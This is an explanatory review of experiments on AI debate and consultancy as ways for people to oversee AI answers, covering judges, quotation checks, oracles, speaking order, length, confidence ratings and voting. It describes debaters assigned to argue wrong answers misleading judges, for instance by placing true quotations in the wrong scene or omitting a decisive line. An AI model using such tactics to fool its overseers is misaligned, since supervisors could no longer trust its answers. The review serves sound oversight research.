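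They then ran an experiment in which 192 people answered difficult two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could chat with GPT-3.5, and half also saw a one-turn debate, with an AI-written argument for each answer. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, which was significantly worse. Those who also saw the debate were right 73% of the time, which wasn't significantly different from GPT-3.5 alone. At best, the debate made people as accurate as they would have been if they had accepted GPT-3.5's answers. The debaters never replied to each other, so this is weak evidence about longer debates.

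Their main experiment, which didn't involve debate, tested whether people can check an AI answer when they have time and internet access. The 106 participants, UK freelancers, each worked through 48 questions from the same four fields. They gave a probability for each answer, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, revised their probability, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and gave a final probability. The researchers told them that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half also received six questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research.

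The guiding questions made no overall difference. Participants were right 73% of the time with them and 74% without (p = 0.19), while GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. After roughly 1,700 hours of research (106 people spending about 20 minutes on each of 48 questions), participants were about as accurate as if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer. This was partly because the guidance was poor. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions would help a non-expert find the mistake.

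After researching, participants on average became more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. One person who couldn't work out a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that fits what one already believes. They may be right, but a reasonable person who searches for an error and doesn't find one should become somewhat more confident. The problem was that these participants couldn't find the errors. To separate bias from lack of skill, the experiment would have needed another group that did the research before seeing GPT-4's answer.

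Trusting the AI's answer is a hard baseline to beat, and most debate experiments don't include it. They compare debate with a consultant who is wrong half the time, which is much easier to beat. In the study by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the right statement about 85% of the time before reading any debate. Someone who had just asked it and accepted its answer would have done far better than the people who read debates between two copies of a stronger model. But trusting the model works only if it is honest, and a supervisor is supposed to check whether it is.

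Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges using an oversight protocol did better than people who just heard a frontier model's own answer. They propose showing judges the model's answer before the protocol begins, to test whether the protocol still works on someone inclined to agree with the model. Debate might do poorly on this test, since it works best when the judge doesn't know which side the model would take. In practice, judges will often know or be able to guess. A person deciding whether a system is safe to use will probably expect the system to say that it is.

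## Do quotations and checking tools help judges?

Verifying a quotation shows only that the words appear in the source. The judge still has to decide whether the debater chose a fair passage and described it correctly, and what the words mean for the question. Even so, when Khan and colleagues surveyed their human judges partway through their trials, 13 of the 16 who replied said they mostly relied on quotations to decide.

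The program that labels quotations as verified requires every word to match the source text, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. It compares only the words, so an accurate quotation passes even if the debater attributes it to the wrong speaker or scene.

### True words in the wrong scene

In one debate between two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, the judge had to decide what part a girl called Teena plays in two chapters of a story. Debater A had the correct answer, that she goes prospecting for uranium with her friend Eddie, finds nothing and has lunch with him. Debater B argued that Eddie teaches her about isotopes on the hike. B quoted a long passage in which Eddie explains how scientists make elements radioactive, and told the judge that this conversation happened during the hike.

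Eddie does give this explanation, but at dinner after the hike. A pointed this out and quoted a line in which Teena's mother asks Eddie what a radioisotope is. The line doesn't mention dinner, but it shows that her mother was part of the conversation, and nobody had suggested that she went on the hike. B gave another genuine but irrelevant quotation from Eddie's explanation, and finally argued that the timing didn't matter. The judge chose A with 85% confidence.

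Debater A won that debate by finding a quotation that located the scene. In another debate published by Khan and colleagues, the honest debater didn't manage this. The question was what a character called Paul is doing in Tangier. In the story, the narrator asks Paul why he is on Earth. Paul says he is doing research for a meat business and asks, "How about you?" The narrator replies that he is scouting for thrill-seeking tourists. Debater B quoted the narrator's reply and attributed it to Paul.

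Debater A told the judge that B had the wrong speaker, but kept repeating a quotation that stopped just before "How about you?" A 35-word passage, from the narrator's question to the first sentence of his own reply, would have shown the change of speaker and fitted easily within A's word limit. The judge complained that neither side had quoted anything like "said Paul", then leaned towards B with 55% confidence, partly because B's statement was "already fully highlighted". A's quotation was also genuine, so the highlighting gave no reason to prefer either side. The judge seems to have taken the highlighting, which confirmed that the quoted words were genuine, as support for B's claim about who spoke them.

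A debater can also mislead by leaving something out. In one consultancy, the judge had to decide why nobody in a small town had heard of a man called Haron Gorka. He is a visitor from another star system, but the consultant had to argue that he was using a false name. It quoted the post office clerk and the police, none of whom knew him. The judge asked directly whether he could be an interstellar visitor. The consultant replied that the text didn't support this, although the story has a line about travelling between stars for centuries from a home near Canopus. The judge chose the wrong answer, and checking every quotation wouldn't have helped, because the consultant had left that line out.

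### Debates with and without quotations

Khan and colleagues compared three versions of debate and consultancy, in which the AI debaters could only quote, only argue, or do both. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, the same model that wrote the arguments. It was most accurate when it saw only quotations, less accurate when it saw both, and least accurate when it saw only arguments, since a debater with the wrong answer could then lie more easily.

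This fits the idea that judges in hidden-text debates benefit mainly from seeing evidence chosen by both sides. B's case about Teena depended on a false statement around the quotation ("during this time"), which a debater limited to quotations couldn't have made. But A couldn't have explained the mistake either, and would have had to rely on the judge to understand the mother's question unaided. A person might also find a list of disconnected passages much harder to follow than GPT-4-Turbo does. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments alongside the quotations in their main experiments because they considered the combination more natural for human readers.

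Neither they nor Michael and colleagues ran this comparison with people. Its arguments-only version also removed all quotations, so it doesn't show what the "verified" label contributes. Testing the label would require a version in which debaters quote freely and the judge can't tell real quotations from invented ones. The label alone may not stop judges from believing unverified quotations, at least when the judges are AI models, which sometimes believed them even after Khan and colleagues had instructed them not to.

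The closest evidence from human judges is the one-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, in which quotations from both sides helped a little. The judges could also see the story, so the quotations may have helped them find the relevant passage more than trust it.

Some correct answers are also hard to support with a quotation. Khan and colleagues noted this problem in 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong, and in 14% the correct answer required a large inference from the text. The figures for consultancies were 5% and 4%. If judges believed only what debaters could quote, some honest debaters would be at a disadvantage, for example when the question is about a character's motive and the story only hints at it.

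A science-fiction story is the final authority on its own events, but a source about the real world may be wrong. Some sources in the COVID-19 debates were misinformation, so a debater could have accurately quoted a false claim. Khan and colleagues expect each field to need its own kind of checkable evidence, such as simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics. They also note that a capable model may know things from its training that it can't cite and that no tool can easily verify.

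### Checking a few claims

An alternative is to let the judge choose which claims to check. A 2026 experiment tried this with AI models in every role, including the judge. The debates were about three invented worlds, each described in about a page. One of the 106 questions was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened the economy of a state called the Ossene Compact. Two copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B read the description and argued for opposing answers over three rounds. The judge couldn't read it, but could put a limited number of questions to an "oracle", another copy of the model with access to the description.

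The judge could ask only whether the text supported a particular assertion, and the oracle was supposed to answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The experimenter tried two judges, one identical to the debaters and one much smaller (Llama 3 8B). The table shows how often the dishonest debater won:

| Questions allowed | Larger judge | Smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| One | 8.8% | 21.4% |
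| Two | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| Five | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| Twenty | 0.0% | – |

Every figure except the last comes from 318 debates, so the larger judge went from about six mistakes without the oracle to about 30 with two questions, a far bigger increase than chance would explain. For the smaller judge, only the increase with two questions is bigger than chance would explain, and not by much. The result for 20 questions comes from just 39 debates, in which the larger judge would probably have made at most one mistake without help.

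The experimenter read the debates that a judge had got right without the oracle and wrong with it. Two kinds of mistake explained most of them. In the first, the oracle wrongly rejected something the honest debater had said. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that one government had paid a penalty in iron "without dispute". The text mentions the payment but not a dispute, so the oracle should have answered "not addressed". It answered "no", which made the honest debater appear to be lying. Mistakes of this kind accounted for about 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes.

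The second kind accounted for about 80% of the smaller judge's errors. The judge asked the oracle about a claim by the dishonest debater that was true but irrelevant, and when the oracle confirmed it, the judge concluded that the dishonest debater was right. In the blockade debate, the dishonest side argued that the Compact's rival had kept control of some mountain passes. Even if the oracle had confirmed this, the judge still wouldn't have known which economy came out ahead.

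A small calculation shows how much a check ought to count. Suppose that an honest debater's claims are true 95% of the time and a dishonest debater's 85%, because most of what a good liar says is true. A judge who is undecided about a debater checks one of their claims with a perfect oracle. If the claim passes, the probability that the debater is honest rises only to

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95+0.85}\approx 53\%.$$

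If a claim fails the check, the probability that its debater is honest drops to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.15), or 25%. A failure should therefore move the judge much more than a pass. But if the oracle wrongly rejects one true claim in ten, honest debaters' claims fail 14.5% of the time and dishonest debaters' 23.5%, so a failure lowers the probability only to about 38%. The smaller judge's error was mostly to give too much weight to passes, while the larger judge relied too heavily on failures reported by an unreliable oracle.

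Limited checking also could barely improve the larger judge's accuracy, which was already 98%. Its success without the oracle suggests that these debaters weren't very good at lying, or that the wording of the answers hinted at which one was correct. The experiment had no unaided judge to rule out clues in the wording. A better oracle might remove the first kind of mistake entirely. The second kind could well affect people, who also tend to trust a speaker after confirming that something they said was true, but nobody has shown that it does in a debate like this.

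The same reasoning applies to verified quotations. If both debaters quote accurately, as they did about Paul, passing the check doesn't favor either one. A quotation helps the judge when the passage would be surprising if the debater's answer were wrong.

### Evidence or explanations

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to fact-check claims. Some saw passages retrieved by a search system, and others saw a language model's explanation of why the claim was true or false. The two groups were about equally accurate, and those who saw the explanation worked faster. But people tended to believe the explanation even when it was wrong.

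Si and colleagues then tried a two-sided display, in which the model explained both why the claim might be true and why it might be false. This made people less likely to agree with the model when it was wrong, but they weren't significantly more accurate than people who read the retrieved passages. Showing passages and explanations together was no better than showing the passages alone.

The two-sided display resembles a debate with one turn and no replies, and the one-sided display resembles a consultancy, so these results fit the earlier experiments with human judges. The comparison isn't exact, because a single model wrote both explanations with no reward for winning, and models in 2023 were much weaker than current ones.

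Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Human-AI Complementarity*, which tested ways of helping people check the factual accuracy of AI outputs. An AI assistant made people more accurate, but they relied on it too much when the display included its verdict, confidence and explanation. They were better at judging when to trust it if the display showed only search results and evidence.

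This is a reason for debate interfaces to show evidence separately from the debaters' descriptions of it, as the list of quotations in the New York University experiments did. The support for that design is indirect, because a fact-checker's search results aren't selected to win an argument, whereas debaters choose every quotation on a judge's screen to help their own side.

### Judges who cite physical evidence

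Drawing judges' attention to physical evidence may also help them. Liu and colleagues had people read debates about detective stories and name the culprit. Of the 369 judges, 242 chose to explain their answer. Those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as a suspect's motive or opportunity.

The 31-point gap is large, but it doesn't show that telling judges to look for physical evidence would make them more accurate. Judges wrote their explanations after choosing, so the choice could have shaped the explanation. If the strongest physical evidence usually pointed to the real culprit, judges who chose correctly for any reason would have had more of it to cite. The debates also covered only four stories. If one had an obvious physical clue and an easy solution, its judges would have tended both to mention the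 clue and to be right. Careful readers may also be more likely both to notice physical details and to judge well.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the association doesn't show that directing attention would help. They suggest testing prompts that ask users to check the evidence behind each argument, and having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before deciding. Checklists like this have made decisions more consistent in other settings, but more consistent decisions aren't necessarily more accurate.

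An experiment could settle this fairly easily by asking a random half of the judges to list the physical evidence against each suspect before choosing. It would need many stories, including some where the physical evidence is misleading. Otherwise, listing the evidence might just teach judges a rule that happens to work on detective stories, and a trained debater could learn to exploit that rule by filling its speeches with physical details.

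### A map of the debate

The one disagreement that matters may be hard to find in a long debate, so a display that leads the judge to it could save a lot of reading. *Conch* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an interactive system for analyzing competitive debates between people. Language models divide a transcript into short blocks and identify the main points of conflict, the narrower disagreements under each one, and how each speaker tries to rebut the other side. The system draws the debate as a spiral, with colors for the points of conflict and lines connecting related blocks. Selecting a block shows the original text.

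One example was a debate on whether job prospects should come first when choosing a university subject. An experienced debater used the display to follow a disagreement about how to make the decision. She saw that the affirmative side had opened the disagreement, the negative side had replied at length, and the affirmative side had closed it. She read those three blocks closely. The affirmative side had presented detailed data, and the negative side had changed its position partway through. She concluded that the affirmative side had won the point.

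The user study involved 27 debaters and coaches in three groups. One group used Conch, one watched a video of the debate and one read a transcript. Everyone completed the same seven tasks, such as listing the main points of conflict and summarising how well each side had performed. The Conch group took 51 minutes on average, compared with 76 for the video group and 94 for the transcript group. They also reported less unnecessary mental effort than the transcript group (1.15 against 3.15, p = 0.046), but not significantly less than the video group.

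The study measured speed, effort and users' opinions of the system, but not whether their analyses were correct. All three groups completed every task, which doesn't show that their summaries were accurate, and a debate about choosing a university subject has no known correct answer to compare with a verdict. The debate lasted 66 minutes, and the average Conch user finished too soon to have listened to all of it. That speed is useful for a coach reviewing a match, but a judge who has to catch a lie could miss the passage that exposes it.

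The judge would also have to trust such a map. Three debate experts reviewed the labels in Chen and colleagues' study and found that about 93% to 95% were correct, depending on the type. A judge who needs help following a debate couldn't check the labels that way. If the system that draws the map makes the same mistakes as the debaters, the map might leave out the disagreement the judge needs to see.

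## Do the order, length and interactivity of a debate change the verdict?

Anyone setting up a debate has to decide whether the judge can ask questions, which side speaks first, how much each side can write, and when the debate ends. The best evidence from human judges is about questions, and allowing them made no difference to accuracy. The evidence on the other choices is weaker because it comes from small trials, AI judges, or comparisons in which something else also changed.

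### Questions from the judge

Khan and colleagues ran interactive debates in which the judge could write to the debaters after the first and second of three rounds. Judges were equally accurate in interactive and static debates. This surprised the researchers, because interaction lets a judge steer the debate towards whatever they are least sure about.

The result rules out a large benefit but not a small one. The 953 verdicts were split about equally among four conditions, so each kind of debate had roughly 240. With samples of that size, the true difference could be about six points in either direction.

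One possible explanation is that the opposing debater already does the questioning for the judge. Another is that the judge can't ask for a passage they don't know exists. Honest debaters ignoring the judge's questions contributed to only 5% of the wrong verdicts in debates.

The New York University pilots had suggested that interaction with the judge does matter, since human debaters struggled when the judge had to stay silent. The AI debaters may have needed less guidance because a second model picked the most persuasive draft of each speech, partly replacing the judge's comments. Questions didn't help AI judges either, as their accuracy fell when a model questioned the debaters between rounds.

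If questions don't improve accuracy, static debate is much more efficient. A transcript of 900 words, the maximum in these debates, takes two to five minutes to read at ordinary speeds. The judges averaged more than nine minutes per verdict, spending over a thousand hours on 6,476 verdicts of all kinds. In an interactive debate the judge must also write comments and wait for replies. Static debate's bigger advantage is that any number of people can judge the same transcript, whereas getting ten verdicts on a question interactively takes ten debates.

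That makes static debate a sensible default for questions about stories. It may be a worse choice when the judge lacks expertise and needs to ask what a term means, but nobody has compared static and interactive debate in that situation.

### Who speaks first

The debates in the study by Liu and colleagues had six turns. Each side set out facts about the crime, then argued that its suspect was guilty, then replied to the other side, and the same side went first at every stage. Judges identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. The researchers had added rhetorical tricks to some debates. Among the 72 judges who read a debate without them, the gap was wider, at 75% against 32%.

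These figures are weaker evidence that speaking first helps than they seem, because there were only four stories and the speaking order never changed within a story. The table shows how often people who explained their verdicts were right about each story, and how six AI models judged the version of each debate without added tricks.

| Story | Side that spoke first | People who were right | AI models that were right |
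|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | Accusing the culprit | 72% | 3 of 6 |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | Accusing the culprit | 66% | 2 of 6 |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Accusing an innocent suspect | 51% | 5 of 6 |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Accusing an innocent suspect | 29% | 3 of 6 |

The first two stories may have been easier. The last two shared a speaking order and still differed by 22 points, which is as large as the gap between the two orders. If order had no effect and the researchers chose at random which two stories would begin with the correct side, they would have picked the two easiest stories one time in six. The reported p-value, below 0.001, treats the 369 verdicts as independent. It is evidence that people did better on one pair of stories than on the other, but it doesn't establish that speaking order was the reason.

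Liu and colleagues argue that they avoided this problem by having the correct side speak first in two stories and second in the other two. This stops the correct side from always having the better position, but two stories in each group are far too few for differences in the stories' difficulty to average out.

The stories do seem to have differed in relevant ways. In *The Diamond Necklace*, the thief's pointed heels had left marks in the carpet, a physical clue that the side accusing her could use. Judges relied mainly on physical evidence in 53 of their explanations for the first two stories and only 3 for the last two. However, the AI models were right in 5 of 12 verdicts on the first two stories, where the correct side spoke first, and 8 of 12 on the last two, where it spoke second. This is slight evidence that the first pair was not easier, though models may not find the same stories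 hard as people do.

Speaking either first or last could give a debater an advantage. The first speaker can frame the question, which may affect how the judge interprets everything that follows. The last speaker can make claims that nobody gets to answer. Liu and colleagues limited the last speaker's advantage by banning new evidence from the rebuttals, but they didn't test the ban separately.

Studies of AI systems disagree about which speaking position has the advantage. A 2025 study led by Carro found that AI judges tended to favor the second speaker, so Carro and colleagues avoided sequential turns in their later study. *When Order Matters* (2026) reports an advantage for early speakers, but in a different setup, where several AI agents discuss a question in turn and the majority answer wins. Even if the studies agreed, designers wouldn't know whom to put first, because they don't know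 which side is right.

### Reversing the order as a test

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) analyses the advantage of speaking last in a simplified mathematical model of debate. Suppose the judge has to estimate a number, and one debater wants the estimate to be high while the other wants it to be low. Call the final estimate $u$ if the debater pushing it up speaks last, and $d$ if the debater pushing it down does. Even when both debaters play perfectly,

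$$\text{error of the debate}\;\geq\;\frac{u-d}{2}.$$

If the estimate ends at 0.7 with one order and 0.4 with the other, at least one of the two estimates is off by 0.15 or more. The larger error is 0.15 only if the truth lies halfway between them.

This suggests testing a verdict by running the debate in both orders, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. If the outcome changes a lot, that is a reason not to trust it. A stable outcome is much weaker evidence that the verdict is right, because a judge who believes a popular falsehood may accept it whoever speaks last. Showing different people a second version of each detective-story debate, with the speakers reversed, would have settled the question about those stories.

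### Simultaneous speeches and swapped positions

One remedy is to have both debaters write at the same time, seeing only the previous rounds, as Khan and colleagues and Carro and colleagues did. Neither side can then tailor its speech to what the other has just written. Both debaters can still make claims in the last round that go unanswered, but this no longer favors one side. The exchange is slower, however, because a debater has to wait until the second round to point out a mistake in the opponent's opening statement. A three-round debate leaves only two opportunities to reply.

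Even when debaters write simultaneously, the judge has to read one speech first. One appears above the other on the screen, and one answer is labelled A. To deal with this, Khan and colleagues showed each AI judge the same transcript twice, with the debaters' positions swapped the second time. This works only if the speeches were simultaneous, because swapping positions in a sequential debate would put replies before the arguments they answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* therefore describes generating a new debate for the reversed order, but then the arguments change along with the positions.

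A person can't judge the same transcript twice with an open mind, so Khan and colleagues instead randomised the positions for human judges. Position made very little difference to their verdicts on debates. It mattered more for unaided judges, who saw only the question and two possible answers. With no arguments to weigh, they may have fallen back on a habit such as picking the first option. These findings concern screen layout, so they don't contradict the result from the detective stories, where one side spoke first and the other could reply.

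Swapping or randomising positions makes a set of debates fair to both sides, but it doesn't make the judge more accurate. Even if speaking order did cause the whole gap between 63% and 41% in the detective-story debates, balancing positions would not raise accuracy, because the researchers had already given the correct side each position about equally often and judges were right in just over half of all debates. A judge who strongly prefers the first speaker will still get many cases wrong, and someone relying on a single verdict doesn't benefit from other debates having the opposite order.

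*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* reports similar evidence from AI judges, which often favored one position, more so in debate than in other protocols. Using both orders made their average choice of position less variable but didn't shift it.

### How much each side can write

Explaining a subtle flaw can take many words, and Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments about physics could be very long. But a higher word limit also gives the judge more to read and the dishonest debater more room to argue and to add padding, which may persuade people on its own.

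Khan and colleagues tested this trade-off with human judges in one of their early trials, which had 32 questions and 578 verdicts. Each argument had 80 to 110 words in one version and 300 to 350 in the other. Over three rounds, the short debates had at most 660 words and the long ones at least 1,800. At 300 words a minute, a judge would need about two minutes to read a short debate and six or seven to read a long one.

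Accuracy in static debates varied by only six points across all the trials with GPT-4 debaters, including this one. So length probably made little difference, and a person could judge about three short debates in the time one longer debate takes. But this trial used stories, where one quoted sentence can settle the question. An argument about physics might need more space than the short limit allows.

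In a survey before this trial, nine of 16 judges said longer debate arguments were easier to judge, and six said length made no difference. This doesn't mean they judged longer arguments more accurately. A longer argument may seem clearer because it leaves fewer obvious gaps, even if the material that fills them is wrong.

When judges made mistakes at the final limit of 150 words, honest debaters had often used their space to repeat quotations. This suggests that they needed to choose better evidence more than they needed extra words. Only 9% of the debates that judges got wrong were hard to follow even for an attentive reader.

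Khan and colleagues found a different weakness in an AI judge, GPT-4-Turbo, which preferred longer arguments even when they were worse. They set strict word limits so that debaters couldn't win by writing more. Because of this bias, results about length from AI judges can't show how length would affect people's verdicts.

Carro and colleagues limited each turn to 100 words, which is within the range of the short version in this trial. They didn't compare this limit with a longer one, and their debates were about unfamiliar science and technology, where judges might have benefited from more explanation.

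### How many rounds

No experiment has randomly assigned human judges to debates with different numbers of rounds. The closest evidence is the two-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, in which a second turn didn't improve accuracy. But those judges could also see the story, so they depended less on the debate.

Comparing the long New York University debates with the short ones would be a misleading way to measure the effect of length, because judges decided when to stop and presumably kept going when they found a question difficult. Judges could then be less accurate in long debates even if every extra round helped them.

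In the survey by Khan and colleagues, none of the 16 judges said that they usually made up their minds after the first round, and seven thought more than three rounds would be useful. These answers show that some judges wanted more argument, but they don't show that more argument would improve their verdicts.

Khan and colleagues tested debates of up to six rounds with AI judges on 400 questions. The judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed about the same. In consultancy, by contrast, accuracy rose with more rounds and more questions from the judge, because consultants defending wrong answers became less convincing.

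It isn't clear why extra rounds of debate didn't help. Khan and colleagues suggest that the dishonest debater becomes more persuasive as the debate goes on, but in another of their analyses, the model that chose between drafts gave the dishonest debater's arguments a lower chance of winning in later rounds. That model saw a placeholder instead of the opponent's latest speech, so it wasn't judging quite the same debate. The weaker judge models may just lose track of long transcripts. People can lose track too, but probably not at the same length, so these results are a poor guide to how many rounds a person should read.

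### Timers and minimum reading times

A judge who skims may miss the sentence that decides the case. To discourage skimming, Liu and colleagues kept each turn closed until the judge had marked the previous one as read, using a button that appeared only after a countdown. Judges could go back to earlier turns at any time. The countdown assumed a speed of 600 words a minute, much faster than most people read, so judges had to spend only 61 to 83 seconds on a whole debate.

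A timer this short prevents people from clicking straight through, but it doesn't ensure that they read. Liu and colleagues still excluded 29 of 400 participants for reading at 400 words a minute or faster. A longer countdown would slow down more of them, but it would also annoy careful people who read quickly, and someone can wait for a countdown to end without looking at the text. Everyone had the same timer, so the study can't show whether it improved verdicts.

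The only comparison of reading times with human judges comes from pilots by Parrish and colleagues, where changing the time limit made almost no difference. Their judges had to search a whole story as well as read the arguments, so an extra minute may have been too little to matter. The result doesn't show that judges who have only the transcript can safely rush through a debate.

### Letting the judge decide when to stop

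A fixed number of rounds wastes time on easy questions and may cut short debates on hard ones. Letting the judge decide when to end the debate could avoid both problems, but judges in the New York University experiments tended to stop too soon.

In principle, a judge with accurate credences can safely choose when to end a debate. If they stop whenever they reach 90% confidence, they will be right nine times out of ten, however many rounds that takes. But a judge who overreacts to the latest speech tends to reach 90% just after an impressive argument, when their confidence is least reliable, and then ends the debate before the other side can reply. Letting judges choose when to stop therefore suits those who already know how much weight to give an unanswered argument. For less experienced judges, a minimum number of rounds would guarantee a reply and still let them continue with a difficult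 case.

Nobody has tested these options against each other. An experiment could randomly assign judges to three fixed rounds, free stopping, or free stopping after a minimum of two rounds. It would need to record reading time as well as accuracy, because free stopping is attractive mainly for the effort it could save on easy questions.

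## Do confidence ratings and panels of judges make verdicts more reliable?

A judge who ends a debate on reaching 90% confidence is assuming that confidence tracks the chance of being correct. The person collecting the verdicts can make the same assumption and keep only the ones judges felt sure of, or can ask several judges the same question and take a vote. Confidence ratings are useful if judges feel less sure when they are wrong, and votes are useful if judges make different mistakes. A debater who can fool most people and leave them feeling certain would defeat either method.

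### Keeping only the confident verdicts

Judges in the static debates run by Khan and colleagues were right about 88% of the time. When the researchers dropped every verdict with a confidence below 75%, they kept 65% of the questions, and accuracy on these was 94%. For every 100 verdicts, this removed about eight of the 12 mistakes, along with about 27 correct verdicts. At every threshold the researchers tried, the remaining verdicts were more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

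Carro and colleagues applied the same method to people who had read debates about unfamiliar science and technology, with weaker results:

| Study | Accuracy of all verdicts | Lowest confidence kept | Share kept | Accuracy of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, static debate | 88% | 75% | 65% | 94% |
| Carro and colleagues | 61.3% | 75 out of 100 | – | 74.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 61.3% | 85 out of 100 | 27.6% | 75.0% |
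| Michael and colleagues, debate between people | 84% | 95% | – | 88% |

In the study by Carro and colleagues, raising the confidence threshold from 75 to 85 improved accuracy by only one point, to 75%. About 60 verdicts met the higher threshold, so the true accuracy could easily be ten points higher or lower. Verdicts below that threshold were right about 56% of the time, little better than guessing. Confidence did separate better verdicts from worse ones, but a supervisor who used the higher threshold would have discarded nearly three-quarters of the verdicts and still been wrong on about a quarter of the remaining questions.

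Khan and colleagues asked for a probability, while Carro and colleagues asked people to rate how confident they felt from 0 to 100, so we can't assume that a threshold that works in one study will work in another. Choosing a threshold requires test questions with known answers.

Judges can become more confident without becoming more accurate. In the study by Carro and colleagues, average confidence rose from 57.4 to 73.4 after a consultancy, although accuracy didn't improve. Confidence rose less after a debate, from 58.2 to 67.9, but accuracy improved. A supervisor who compared the protocols by the judges' confidence would have chosen consultancy.

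Someone also has to decide what happens to the questions set aside. If they are mostly hard ones, the filter leaves a model unsupervised on the questions where supervision matters most. It could also give a losing debater a reason to confuse the judge, since an uncounted verdict is better for that debater than a defeat. Michael and colleagues see some value in uncertain verdicts, because they hope a judge who can't follow a complicated argument will report being unsure instead of confidently choosing the wrong answer. That depends on judges recognizing when they don't understand an argument.

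### How well judges know when they are right

Filtering verdicts by confidence can work even if the stated probabilities are wrong, as long as judges give higher ones when they are right. In Khan and colleagues' static debates, judges were right about 77% of the time when their confidence was below 75%, so they were underconfident on those verdicts. Calibration matters when someone needs to know how much to trust a particular verdict.

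Michael and colleagues measured it with the expected calibration error. They sorted verdicts into groups by stated confidence, each ten percentage points wide, and compared the average confidence in each group with how often its verdicts were right:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of verdicts in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a judge claims 95% on half of their verdicts and is right on 88% of those, and claims 70% on the other half and is right on 75%. The gaps are seven points and five points, so the error is 0.06. Overconfidence and underconfidence both count as errors, and zero is perfect.

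The error for final verdicts was 0.11 in debates between people and 0.17 in consultancies with human consultants. When GPT-4 argued instead, the error was 0.16 for debate and 0.17 for consultancy. Below 90% confidence, judges of debates between people tended to be underconfident, while judges of human consultants were overconfident. This fits the accuracy results, since a dishonest consultant can make a weak case look complete.

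Judges who reported more than 90% confidence were overconfident in all four conditions. In debates between people, verdicts with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time, only four percentage points more often than all verdicts in those debates. A supervisor who acted only on near-certain verdicts would therefore have gained very little.

A low calibration error can also be misleading. When Michael and colleagues included the credences judges gave during the exchange as well as at the end, debates between GPT-4 debaters had the lowest error. They attribute this to the many credences between 50% and 60%, where judges happened to be well calibrated. A judge who answered 50% every time would be perfectly calibrated if half their choices were right, but no confidence threshold could separate their right verdicts from their wrong ones.

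### Learning from the right answer

The judges in New York saw the correct answer after every debate so that they could learn from their mistakes. Michael and colleagues point out that people using debate with AI systems may not get this feedback. Debate would hardly be needed if someone could tell the judge the right answer.

Immediate feedback can correct a bad habit, such as believing whichever debater quotes more, but it corrects overconfidence slowly. A judge who claims 95% confidence but is right 88% of the time averages two or three mistakes in 20 such verdicts. A perfectly calibrated judge would make two or more about a quarter of the time, so the overconfident judge could reasonably blame bad luck. Participants in the New York study judged about 22 sessions each on average, and only some of those ended in a near-certain verdict. So it is unsurprising that they were still overconfident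 despite the feedback and a scoring rule that penalized confident mistakes.

Feedback may also teach judges things that are useful only in the experiment. The New York judges had to work out which answer the question's writer had marked correct, even if that answer was debatable. Michael and colleagues say this required knowing how the writers produced the questions and what mistakes they might make. A judge could improve at this without getting better at evaluating arguments.

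Khan and colleagues gave judges no feedback after initial training, and the judges' confidence ratings still separated good verdicts from bad ones. This is some evidence that judges don't need constant feedback, but these judges were carefully selected, and all the questions were about the same kind of story. Supervisors could likewise train people on questions with known answers before giving them the real ones. This would work only if the training questions resembled the real ones, including in how hard the debaters try to deceive. None of these studies compared judges who received feedback with similar judges who didn't.

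### When a majority vote helps

Suppose three judges each have probability $p$ of being right, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p)=3p^2-2p^3.$$

Suppose three judges decide independently and the majority vote becomes the verdict. If each judge is right 60% of the time, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. If each judge is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right 42.5% of the time, which is worse than a single judge. Larger panels increase both effects. With seven judges, the majority is right 71.0% of the time in the first case and 39.2% in the second.

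These calculations assume that judges make mistakes independently, which is unlikely when they read the same debate. If all three always make the same mistakes, their majority vote is right only as often as a single judge's.

Even a partial overlap can remove most of the gain. Imagine that three-fifths of the questions are straightforward and each judge gets 90% of those right. The other two-fifths contain a misleading argument, and each judge gets only 15% of those right. A single judge is still right 60% of the time overall:

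| | Share of questions | One judge | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | 60% | 90% | 97.2% |
| Misleading | 40% | 15% | 6.1% |
| All | 100% | 60% | 60.8% |

The panel gains less than one point, and it does worse than a single judge on the questions where the judges need the most help. *SLMJury* (2026), which tested AI judges outside debate, reports that the best three-judge panel beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

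### Votes among human judges

Carro and colleagues tested voting by regrouping judgements they had already collected. They grouped 216 people from three of their experiments into 72 panels of three, whose members had all read the same debate. The members had answered separately and didn't know they would be on a panel. The majority was right in 43.1% of panels before reading the debate and in 62.5% afterwards.

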